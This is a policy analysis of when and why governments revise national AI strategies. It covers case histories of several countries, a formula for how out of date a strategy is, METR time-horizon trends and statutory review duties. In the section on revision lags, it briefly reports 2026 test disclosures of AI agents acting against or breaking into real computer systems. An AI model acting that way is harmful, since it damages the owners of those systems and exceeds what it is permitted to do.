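ChatGPT came out four months before the white paper. Officials added passages on large language models and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for them, but the approach came from a July 2022 policy paper. The white paper would have appeared without ChatGPT, perhaps sooner, because officials would have had less to add. If it supplemented the governance chapter of the 2021 strategy, it counts as a revision, and Britain's first-revision interval is 18 months, not the four years recorded earlier. If it only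 carried out what the strategy had announced, the interval remains four years.

The government responded to generative AI mainly by building new institutions, and left the text of its 2021 strategy unchanged. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The government was among the first to have staff testing the most advanced models, although its strategy alone would have made it seem slow to respond.

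A new strategy document followed the next change of government. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and 22 days later the science secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to draft an AI Opportunities Action Plan. In early August the government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had set aside no money for them. Clifford was due to report in September. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, along with a response in which it committed to taking forward all 50 recommendations.

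Clifford recommended increasing publicly owned computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, creating "AI growth zones" with faster planning permission for data centres, and setting up a unit to support British companies building advanced models. This was a sharp change from the August cuts. In its June 2025 spending review, the finance ministry restored up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer. In July the science department published a compute roadmap explaining how it would reach Clifford's target, and in January 2026 it reported on the plan's first year.

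The election explains why the plan came when it did. The new government commissioned it so quickly that another cause is unlikely, and Clifford's brief was about growth and productivity, Labour's main themes. Progress in AI explains the plan's subject better than its date, since a new government in 2015 would hardly have spent its first month on a plan for AI. Spending decisions also fit this explanation, because ministers cut computing projects before they had a plan and funded one of them again afterwards.

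### China

Of the five countries, only China still takes its main goals from its original strategy. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, 16 months after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and sets goals for three dates.

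| Year | Position aimed at | Core AI industry, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | More than 150 billion |
| 2025 | Leading in some technologies, after major breakthroughs | More than 400 billion |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion |

The government has since issued further plans and rules without cancelling the 2017 plan. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020. The five-year plan of 2021 named AI among the technologies of national importance. After ChatGPT's release, regulators published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023 and final ones in July, which made China one of the first countries with binding rules on such services.

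The largest addition is "AI Plus". Premier Li Qiang used the term in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, and the State Council published guidelines for it on 26 August 2025. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it wants AI to be part of the whole economy and society. The emphasis moved from catching up in research and building an industry in 2017 to using AI everywhere in 2025, a shift similar to those in Singapore and Canada.

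Advances in AI clearly shaped these guidelines, because officials could not have set an adoption target for AI agents in 2017. Their timing depended more on the planning calendar. 2025 was a target year of the 2017 plan and the last year of the five-year plan then in force. In October the Communist Party included AI Plus in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. The State Council had also used this form before, in its 2015 guidelines for "Internet Plus". A document on spreading AI through the economy would probably have appeared around 2025 even without the advances in chatbots and agents, though it would have been less ambitious.

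Keeping the old plan assures provinces, companies and banks that the 2030 goal will stand, and lets officials add measures without reopening it. But the plan's numbers became outdated. Official estimates put the core AI industry above 500 billion yuan in 2022, so China passed its 2025 target about three years early, and the State Council did not update the target.

China also shows how much the definition of a revision matters. If only a replacement counts, the 2017 plan has gone more than nine years without a revision, longer than any strategy in the EU data went before its first. If supplements count, as they do here, the first revision was the industry ministry's action plan, five months after the original. Neither figure captures the fact that China changes its AI policy often but has never changed its main strategy.

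### What five large or rich states cannot show

New capabilities best explain the timing of two of the nine revisions, Singapore's second strategy and Biden's order, both released within about a year of ChatGPT. Elections or new leaders best explain the timing of the American and British action plans and "AI for All". The remaining four followed expiring funds, an old promise, a new council and a planning cycle. This suggests that a sudden, public advance can force a revision by itself, while the steadier progress since then has mostly shaped revisions that would have happened anyway. Nine cases sorted by judgement cannot prove this, and another coder could reasonably put Singapore's refresh or "AI for All" in the first group.

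All five governments revised their strategies, so their histories, like their official reasons for revising, offer no comparison with governments that did not revise. Britain had an election in 2024 and wrote a new plan, but several other countries had elections that year and did not write one. Measuring the effect of an election would require comparing strategies of the same age in countries that had one and countries that did not.

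These governments also have far more capacity than most of the 95 with a strategy. ETHOS reported that Singapore topped an International Monetary Fund index of readiness for AI. The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier systems, and Britain, Canada and Singapore run institutes that test them. In June 2026 BetaKit's newsletter reported that Canada had joined the countries and organisations with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then withheld from the general public. Officials in Ottawa or London can see what a new system does before the public hears of it. Ministries in Zambia and Jamaica, which both adopted strategies in 2024, usually have to rely on news reports and outside consultants, so they may not be able to publish a text within six months of the decision.

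All five countries also centralise decisions. A president, a cabinet with a firm majority, or a ruling party can order a plan and publish it within months. Coalition governments, and federal states where regions control education or research, have more people to consult. Germany and Belgium would be better cases for studying how such governments revise their strategies.

The record is weakest on why governments revised their strategies. Ministers' speeches, official texts and the order of events are public, but most of the memos in which officials argued for or against a revision are not. The timing of a revision may match an election or a budget more closely than the release of a new AI system, but that doesn't show what would have happened to the strategy if the election had gone the other way.

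## How far strategies fall behind AI systems

A national AI strategy is already somewhat out of date when the government publishes it, because officials collected the facts in it months earlier. Its information keeps ageing until the next revision. The drafting time, d, and the interval between revisions, T, both in years, are enough to estimate how old that information is.

### A formula for the age of a strategy

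Suppose officials take stock of AI when they start drafting and add nothing afterwards. Their information is d years old on publication and d + T years old just before the next revision comes out. It ages steadily in between, so its average age lies halfway between those two values:

average age = d + T/2

For example, if a government assesses AI systems in January 2025, publishes its strategy in January 2026 and does not revise it until January 2031, the strategy's information is one year old at publication and six years old at revision. Its average age over those five years is three and a half years.

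Six and 12 months are both reasonable values for d, because in the five countries with the best-documented histories, revisions were published three to 18 months after the first public sign of them. In the EU, the median time to a first revision is five years.

| Interval (T) | Drafting time (d) | Age on publication | Age just before the next revision | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
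| 5 years | 6 months | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 years | 6 months | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drafting a strategy six months faster lowers its average age by as much as revising it a year sooner. Faster drafting matters little to a government on a five-year cycle, because most of the strategy's age comes from the interval between revisions. If a government revises every year and takes a year to draft, its officials are drafting continuously, and drafting accounts for two-thirds of the strategy's age.

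The formula overstates the age of some passages because officials sometimes add material late in drafting, as the British did with large language models in their 2023 white paper. But it understates the average age when revisions come at irregular intervals. A government that revises after two years and then after eight has an average interval of five years, but it spends eight of those ten years in the longer gap. The T/2 term should then be 3.4 years instead of 2.5. In general, that term should be the average of T² divided by twice the average of T.

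### How much AI changes in that time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve, the 50% time horizon. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators arrive at a horizon. They pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and average the times of the successful attempts. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Finally, the evaluators fit a curve to the agent's results, which in its simplest form is

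p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are rather than how long AI agents work on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies a lot among tasks that take people a similar amount of time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

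The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's original estimate, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

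Dividing the average age of a strategy's information by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that officials have missed.

| Interval (T) | Drafting time (d) | Average age | Doublings, one every 4 months | Doublings, one every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 3.5 years | 10.5 | 6 |
| 5 years | 6 months | 3 years | 9 | 5.1 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 2.5 years | 7.5 | 4.3 |
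| 3 years | 6 months | 2 years | 6 | 3.4 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 3 | 1.7 |

After ten and a half doublings, the best models can complete tasks about 1,450 times as long. Even if a government revises its strategy every year and spends six months drafting it, the best models can complete tasks eight times as long as those they could complete when officials assessed them.

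These multiples do not mean that AI has become 1,450 times as capable, because a doubling early in the trend represents less progress than a later one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

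The doubling time of METR's time horizons looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For a five-year cycle with a year of drafting, that gives roughly 9.5 to 11.7 doublings. The horizons changed much more, by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but an error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the number of doublings. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time too.

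### If progress is speeding up

The trend may already be too slow for the newest models. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on 11 weeks of research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI.

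Rearranging the formula shows what a faster pace would require of governments. To keep the average age of its information at A years, a government needs an interval of

T = 2 × (A − d)

Suppose a government takes six months to draft a strategy and accepts being six doublings behind on average. If the doubling time is four months, six doublings take two years, so the government can revise every three years. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would have to revise every year. At that faster pace, a government that needs a year to draft could not meet the standard, because its information would already be six doublings old on publication.

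However, a two-month doubling time is a guess about the future, and METR's evidence for the speed-up is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the evaluators analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. At 1.4, the government in the example would need to revise a little less than every two years. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

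### What one measure of software tasks leaves out

METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. Most work covered by a national AI strategy is different. Teachers, nurses and civil servants deal with other people, know the history of a case, and often cannot say exactly what a correct answer would be. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test marks it.

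The November update included some tasks of this kind. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts in the style of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. The comparison relies on horizons estimated from a different index of AI capability, so it does not refute METR's own measurements. But it is a good reason not to apply the four-month doubling time to a whole economy.

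The number of doublings is therefore best read as a high estimate of how much has changed for most of a strategy, but a fair one for its passages on software, cyber security and AI research. The strategies' ages in years do not depend on METR's measure.

### How long eight governments took

Governments do not revise their strategies at regular intervals, so the model needs checking against real dates. Three changes in AI are recent and distinct enough for this: the release of ChatGPT, the arrival of reasoning models, and the July 2026 disclosures about AI agents acting against real computer systems in tests. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available one, in September 2024.

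The table gives the lag in calendar months from each change to the first national strategy text that took account of it, with the date of that text in brackets. Laws, guidance and new institutions do not count. "Or more" marks a lag measured to the first strategy text after the change, the earliest in which the government could have responded, whether or not it did. A dash means no later strategy text is on record.

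| Country | Chatbots (November 2022) | Reasoning models (September 2024) | Agents that break into systems (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 (March 2023) | 4 or more (January 2025) | – |
| United States | 11 (October 2023) | 10 or more (July 2025) | – |
| Singapore | 13 (December 2023) | 20 or more (May 2026) | – |
| Spain | 18 (May 2024) | – | – |
| Philippines | 20 (July 2024) | – | – |
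| Ireland | 24 (November 2024) | 2 or more (November 2024) | – |
| China | 33 (August 2025) | 11 or more (August 2025) | – |
| Canada | 43 (June 2026) | 21 or more (June 2026) | – |

The median lag for chatbots is 19 months, but the sample is favourable because all eight countries in it revised their strategies. Britain's lag would be 26 months if the 2023 white paper were not counted as a supplement to its strategy.

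The EU gives a fairer picture of the lag. When ChatGPT came out, 19 member states had not yet revised their strategies, and at least 11 have done so since. The median lag is the time until the tenth revision. If the other eight governments have still not revised, the tenth was Sweden's, in February 2026, and the median is 39 months. If those eight revised as early as the evidence allows, it is 26 months. Both figures assume that each new text deals with chatbots.

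The model predicts a similar lag. A change in AI can come at any point in a government's cycle, so officials next take stock T/2 years later on average, and they publish d years after that. The average lag is therefore d + T/2, the same as the average age. With a five-year interval, this is 36 to 42 months. The lag for the EU governments was probably slightly shorter, as one would expect if ChatGPT made some of them revise early.

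The effect of reasoning models on national strategies is harder to trace because these models changed how AI works without giving the public a new product as striking as ChatGPT. Ireland's refresh came out eight weeks after the preview of o1, but it was probably almost finished when the preview appeared, so the short gap is little evidence of a quick response. The clearest responses are indirect and concern AI agents, many of which depend on reasoning models. China set adoption targets for agents 11 months after the preview. Singapore took 20 months to put the growing autonomy of agents into its strategy, and Canada took 21.

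The last column is empty, as the model predicts. The shortest possible lag is d, so a government that began drafting in July 2026 and took six months would publish in January 2027. Singapore and Canada had both just published. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Singapore's refresh covers the governance of autonomous systems, and the Canadian strategy covers cyber defence and threat detection, according to the law firm Blakes. Neither subject shows that officials were planning for AI agents that attack computer systems. The most capable models may already have had this ability in the spring of 2026, and anyone who dates the change to then would need to read both texts to see whether officials had planned for it.

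These lags cover only national strategies. Governments often act sooner by other means, as China did with its rules on generative AI and Singapore did with its framework for AI agents.

### Which parts of a strategy need to keep up

Most of a strategy arguably does not need to change with each new model. A country needs trained people, computing power and good research whether the best system is a chatbot or an agent. The Government of Canada calls the six pillars of its strategy an "enduring foundation" but adds that "our implementation of them must adapt as the world changes". Singapore followed the same reasoning when it kept the ten enablers of 2023 in its refresh.

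The objection is largely right about institutions. The three research institutes funded by Canada's 2017 strategy still have a central role nine years later, although AI has changed greatly. Governments also need some parts of a strategy to last. Canada's new strategy looks ten years ahead, according to Global Government Forum. At one doubling every four months, that is 30 doublings. Nobody can plan for particular AI systems that far ahead, so a ten-year strategy has to rest on things that change more slowly.

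Other parts become outdated within a few years.

| Part of the strategy | What makes it outdated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk | AI systems can do new things | Ireland's 2024 refresh covered chatbots, but agents had become the main concern by 2026 |
| Definitions | New systems fall outside the wording | The OECD reworded its definition of an AI system in 2023, four years after adopting it |
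| Plans for computing power | Prices, shortages and energy limits change | Singapore wanted to secure more in 2023 and to use it efficiently in 2026 |
| Skills | AI takes over some of the tasks that people are training for | Singapore added people who combine a profession with AI to its talent policy |
| Research institutes | Little, unless funding stops | Canada's three institutes, since 2017 |
| Responsibility within government | Elections and reorganisations, more than AI | Britain moved AI policy to a new department in 2023 |

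Plans for computing power are the hardest of these to keep current, because they go out of date quickly but take years to carry out. Canada wants a public supercomputer by 2031. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every four months, it will double about 15 times between the announcement and the machine's arrival. A government can reduce the risk of buying outdated hardware by setting the budget and purpose early and choosing the hardware late.

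The objection is weakest on skills, which only appear to change slowly. Singapore's 2023 target of 15,000 AI practitioners, for example, assumes that building and running AI will still take about as many specialists, which becomes less likely as AI models write more of the software. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so plans to train programmers probably need reviewing more often than plans to train nurses. Even the lasting parts of a strategy rest on assumptions about what AI can do, and officials should write those assumptions down so that their successors can tell when one no longer holds.

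Governments can also revise different parts of a strategy on different timetables. The age formula applies to each part separately. Suppose a government revises its main strategy every five years and a short annex on risks, definitions and computing power every year, and takes six months to draft each. On average, the information is then three years old in the main text and one year old in the annex. Singapore already does something like this with its framework for AI agents. But people who read only the main strategy will not see the newer material, so the main text needs to name the annex and specify which applies when they conflict.

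## Whether scheduled reviews happen and what they change

If drafting takes six months, revising a strategy every two years instead of every five halves the average age of its information. In 2020 the Hungarian government promised to review its strategy every two years, but more than four years later it had not published any reviews.

### Hungary's promise

The Hungarian government announced its strategy in a decree on 8 September 2020 (Hlács, *Hungary's National AI Strategy 2020-2030*, 2021), so reviews fell due in September 2022 and September 2024. A copy of the text dated 2024 (Hungarian Government, *Magyarország Mesterséges Intelligencia Stratégiája*, 2024) describes a "living" strategy that needs continuous oversight and fine-tuning as the technology develops.

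Ferenczy (2025), in *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, checked the status of 22 of the 71 goals in Hungary's AI strategy. The strategy ran to 2030, but 19 of the 22 goals had deadlines before the end of 2022. The first review would have come as most of the plan's deadlines were passing, and officials could have used it to write the next set of actions. As of February 2025, they had published neither a review nor new actions.

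The government had met some of the goals. It published the funding for its AI accelerator centres six months early, and a 5-petaflop supercomputer began operating about nine months late. Other goals became hard to track. The strategy included a campaign to teach 100,000 people the basics of AI, but Ferenczy could find no figures on how many finished the course. The state's registration of the campaign's web addresses expired in July 2024, and a gambling company took over one of them, keeping the old design and logos to promote its own services. The course moved to another site.

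Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, name only three EU countries that had set performance indicators for their AI policies, and Hungary is one of them, with Finland and France. Ferenczy puts more weight on reorganisation. The ministry in charge of the strategy became a different ministry, its minister resigned, and it was less clear who was responsible for projects.

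EU funding may also have played a part. The Hungarian Government wrote in 2020 that a comprehensive AI strategy was practically a precondition for winning the EU's centrally managed AI funds in 2021–2027. A funder that asks only whether a strategy exists gives officials no reason to review it. Ferenczy suspects that Hungary wrote its strategy mainly to meet EU expectations. Tibor Gulyás, a government adviser who helped develop it, disagreed and told Ferenczy in an interview that it grew out of Hungary's own view of AI's importance. Even if Gulyás is right about the origins, nobody outside the government could insist on the reviews.

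| Review due | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | No published review |
| September 2024 | No published review, but the OECD recorded the strategy as under review around the end of the year |
| September 2026, under the new yearly promise | No published review on record by early December |

Holding the promised reviews on time would have helped Hungary less than it seems. A review in September 2022 would have come out about two months before ChatGPT, too early for officials to know what was coming. The 2024 review mattered more. If officials had finished it on time and rewritten the strategy, Hungary would have responded to chatbots 22 months after ChatGPT's release, rather than 34 months after it, when the renewed strategy came out in September 2025.

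The Library of the Hungarian Parliament (2025) calls the 2025 document the "reviewed" strategy, so it can count as the second review, a year late. The new version adds measures on EU rules and language models but keeps the headline targets. According to the ministry's statement in Trade Magazin, Hungary still aims for 15 percent GDP growth from AI, a 26 percent rise in average company productivity and a million higher-value jobs by 2030, all compared with 2020. The ministry said the 2020 objectives were still relevant. That may be true, but the Hungarian Government based its original growth estimates on a 2017 study, published five years before ChatGPT was released.

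In April 2026, voters replaced the Hungarian government that had promised to review the AI strategy every year. A new Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council, with a mandate to help shape the strategy, had first met on 15 December 2025, according to *The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council adopts a closing declaration*, from NMHH, the country's media and communications regulator. Gergely (2026), in *A magyar kormány is a mesterséges intelligencia felé fordult*, reports that in July the new government announced a €500 million AI programme and said Hungary would join the EU's scheme for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. In September the education minister promised an education strategy by the end of the year that would include an AI strategy for teaching, according to Haász (2026), in *Lannert Judit év végére ígéri az oktatási stratégiát*. The new ministers are making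 AI policy on their own timetable. They may well be reviewing the strategy internally, but they may also feel no duty to keep a predecessor's promise.

### The EU's Coordinated Plan

The European Commission and the member states launched the Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018. It was to run until 2027, with regular monitoring and review. In February 2020 the Commission proposed that a revised plan be adopted by the end of that year, and the review came out in April 2021, less than four months late. That is a reasonable delay for a document that 27 governments had to discuss during a pandemic.

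No comparable review has followed. In its November 2025 report, the OECD still describes the plan as launched in 2018 and reviewed in 2021. The 2021 review also barely changed the plan's main investment target. In 2018 the Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to pass €20 billion a year during the 2020s, and the OECD gives the current target as at least €20 billion a year by 2030. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found the investment targets vague and outdated, and noted that they had not changed since 2018.

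No document has formally replaced the Coordinated Plan. Its closest successor is the European Commission's "AI Continent" action plan of 9 April 2025 (*„MI-kontinens" cselekvési terv*, 2025, in its Hungarian version), which sets out measures to make the EU a leading power in AI, including more computing capacity and simpler rules. The Commission published it while the OECD was still measuring progress on the Coordinated Plan on the Commission's behalf, so a ministry that wants to align its national strategy with the EU's now has two plans to choose from. Ministries told the OECD that the older plan's goals were valuable but that they needed more practical guidance on reaching them.

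The EU also has a yearly review that does take place on schedule. Under its Digital Decade programme, a set of digital targets for 2030, the European Commission reports on each country every year and makes recommendations. In 2024 it made 16 to Hungary. A year later it found that Hungary had addressed 13 percent of them, or two, and only by making "some changes". The recommendations cover all digital policy, not just AI, and one year is a short time to carry out 16 of them. Still, this is a rare measurement of how much a scheduled review changed in the country reviewed, and the change was small.

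### Review duties in four laws

Legislators in the United States, South Korea, Japan and the EU have written duties to renew plans or review rules into their AI laws.

| Law | Duty | Interval | Who must act | Dates up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act (2021) | Update the federal AI research plan | At least every 3 years | A committee of federal agencies | First plan due January 2023, published May 2023; update due May 2026 |
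| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Draw up a basic plan for AI | Every 3 years | The science minister, with the approval of the presidential AI committee | No renewal due before about 2029 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) | Draw up a basic plan for AI | None in the Act; yearly for now under the plan | A headquarters led by the prime minister drafts it and the cabinet adopts it | First plan adopted December 2025; first yearly change due about December 2026 |
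| EU AI Act, Article 112 (2024) | Assess whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses | Yearly | European Commission | August 2025 and August 2026, or not until August 2027 on a narrower reading |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 (2024) | Evaluate the whole Act | Every 4 years | European Commission | First due August 2029 |

The American duty has the longest record. Congress gave the committee two years from 1 January 2021 to produce a research plan with goals, priorities and metrics. The White House published it on 23 May 2023, nearly five months late. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for suggestions for the next plan, more than a year before it was due. The consultation doesn't prove that the next plan came out on time. Confirming that would require finding a plan that the committee issued under the Act, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a different document.

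In the same Act, Congress also created an advisory committee of outside experts and required its first report within a year of passage, by January 2022. The Commerce Department did not appoint the members until that April, after the deadline had passed, and they published the report in 2023.

South Korea's interval is the same as the American one, but its plan is broader. It covers all of AI policy, including talent and public trust, so it counts as a national AI strategy under the definition used here. South Korea will therefore be the best test of a statutory cycle for strategies, with results from about 2029. The committee that must approve the plan published a draft national action plan in December 2025, a month before the Act took effect.

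Japan's legislators, by contrast, told the government to review how the Act was working as circumstances changed, but set no interval or date. The cabinet went further in its first basic plan, of 23 December 2025, which commits it to yearly changes for the time being. A later cabinet can drop the yearly cycle without amending any law. The commitment is therefore as fragile as Hungary's, although it has the advantage that the prime minister leads the body that has to keep it.

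Article 112 of the EU AI Act is the most elaborate of the four, but its first deadline is unclear. The Commission must assess the two lists "once a year" after the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, which suggests a first deadline of August 2025. But most of the Act, including Article 112, only began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could argue that the first assessment is due in August 2027. The Commission must send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of member states, but the Article doesn't require a public report on this assessment, so outsiders may not learn which deadline it followed.

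The Commission has missed other deadlines in the Act, so its scheduled reviews may also be late. A code of practice for general-purpose AI models was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July. Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026 and were also late. The Commission made its most important attempt to change the Act outside the review schedule. In November 2025 it proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and businesses were complaining. The first of the four-yearly reports under Article 112, on subjects such as transparency rules, is not due until August 2028.

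None of the four laws sets a penalty for a missed review. In the EU, a member state or the Parliament can take the Commission to court for failing to act. Sweden did so successfully after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to define which chemicals disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in 2015, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Under the other three laws, the realistic remedy is for legislators to question the government in parliament or Congress.

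### Evaluations that stay in the drawer

A review needs evidence of what the last strategy achieved. More than half of the EU's member states told the OECD that they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few published the results. The OECD also found that fewer than half used well-defined indicators, so some of the evaluations must have described activity without a clear way to measure its results.

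The figures also show that governments often evaluate a strategy without revising it, at least for years. "More than half" of 27 is at least 14, and only ten governments had revised their strategies by the end of 2024, so at least four had evaluated a strategy and left it unchanged. They may have concluded that it was working, but without the published results, nobody can tell whether they did or simply ignored the evaluation. The OECD adds that coordination suffers where each ministry monitors its own projects. A strategy is hard to evaluate as a whole when nobody combines the ministries' results.

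Pelissari and colleagues argue that most strategies are aspirational and lack a way to track progress. They developed a method for choosing indicators while advising on the revision of Brazil's strategy, another "living" document. They began with 56 indicators from a Brazilian research centre, such as measures of AI adoption and training, and counted how often each appeared in 12 national strategies. This gave them 30 indicators that Brazil could feasibly collect, which they matched to the nine themes of the Brazilian strategy. Several themes had few matching indicators, so the government could neglect them without anyone noticing.

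The method is sensible, but it measures how well a strategy could be monitored rather than whether it is. Argentina's 2019 plan, one of the 12, has more than 70 indicators for its 79 actions. Hungary's case shows that indicators do little if nobody has to report on them.

The same study dates Canada's first progress report to 2023, six years after the strategy. This leaves out the assessment that Accenture and CIFAR published in 2020, which Aaronson counted as a finished evaluation. Including it improves Canada's record, because it came out before the government renewed the funding in 2021. Germany did better still. In 2018 its government promised to develop the strategy further in early 2020, and in December 2020 it adopted an update that, as Pelissari and colleagues note, included an analysis of the original. But the update's biggest change, an increase in planned spending from €3 billion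 to €5 billion, came from the June 2020 economic stimulus package, not from the analysis.

Independent auditors can publish findings that ministries would rather keep private, but their reports tend to come after the government has decided what to do next. This happened twice in France. In April 2023 the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, examined the research side of the country's first AI strategy and concluded that the strategy still needed structure and a lasting basis. The second phase had already been running for months. In November 2025 the auditors published a broader report on that second phase and called for stronger coordination from the prime minister's office. The government had announced the third phase that February.

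Auditors examine money the government has already spent, so they can hardly finish before a phase ends, but ministers want the next phase ready by then. The late findings are therefore not the auditors' fault. A government could ask for a short audit halfway through each phase, which would cover fewer results but arrive in time for officials to use it in planning the next one.

### Compliance in older fields

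National AI strategies are too recent to give a reliable rate of compliance with review schedules, but American air pollution rules have a much longer record. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to complete a review of its air quality standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The standards set a maximum concentration for each of six common pollutants. The table counts each final EPA decision to change or keep the health-based standard for a pollutant.

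| Pollutant | Reviews completed | Gaps between them, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 4, 11, 7, 5 |
| Particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10, 9, 6, 8, 4 |
| Lead | 2008, 2016 | 8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 11, 14, 8 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14, 9 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 9, 17 |

The EPA met its five-year deadline in only three of 17 cases, and the median gap was nine years. It missed the others despite having a large scientific staff and a clear legal duty.

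The duty to review was still useful, because citizens can sue the EPA when it misses a deadline and force a review that would otherwise take even longer. The American Lung Association sued over particle pollution in the 1990s, and a federal court ordered the review that produced the 1997 standard. In 2005 another court ordered a review of the lead standard, which the EPA had set in 1978 and never finished reviewing. The EPA completed that review in 2008 and cut the limit to a tenth of the old one.

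British ministers work under a similar five-year rule, but the courts do not enforce it. Since 2015, a minister who makes regulations that affect business must normally include a clause that requires a review within five years. The reviewers must report whether the regulations met their aims and whether lighter regulation would achieve them. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the quality of these reviews, has complained that departments submit fewer reviews than are due. The regulations stay in force even if a department skips the review.

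The EPA's ozone reviews take years because they have to withstand lawsuits from industry. AI strategies don't face that test, so ministries should find it easier than the EPA did to review them on schedule. Hungary's case suggests that ministries also find it easier to ignore the schedule.

### Whether a date forces attention or produces a routine

Supporters of scheduled reviews argue that a fixed date gets busy ministers to give some attention to a subject they would otherwise leave until a crisis. Sceptics answer that officials will change as little as possible, because the date is their only reason for writing the review.

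The history of the American research plan supports the sceptics. The first version, in 2016, had seven strategies for federal AI research. The 2019 update added an eighth, on partnerships with companies, and the 2023 update added a ninth, on international cooperation. The 2023 update came out six months after ChatGPT, when a thorough review might have involved reconsidering the 2016 list. Officials did rewrite the text under each heading, and long-term research goals should not change with every product launch. But neither update dropped a strategy, so the revisions look more like upkeep than a fresh assessment.

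The air quality reviews, by contrast, seem to have been substantive. The EPA changed the health standard in 11 of the 23 reviews in the table and kept it in the other 12. An agency that treated the reviews as a formality would not have changed its standards about half the time, especially when each change brought lawsuits. Keeping a standard can also be a considered decision. The EPA kept its carbon monoxide limits three times while cleaner cars brought concentrations far below them.

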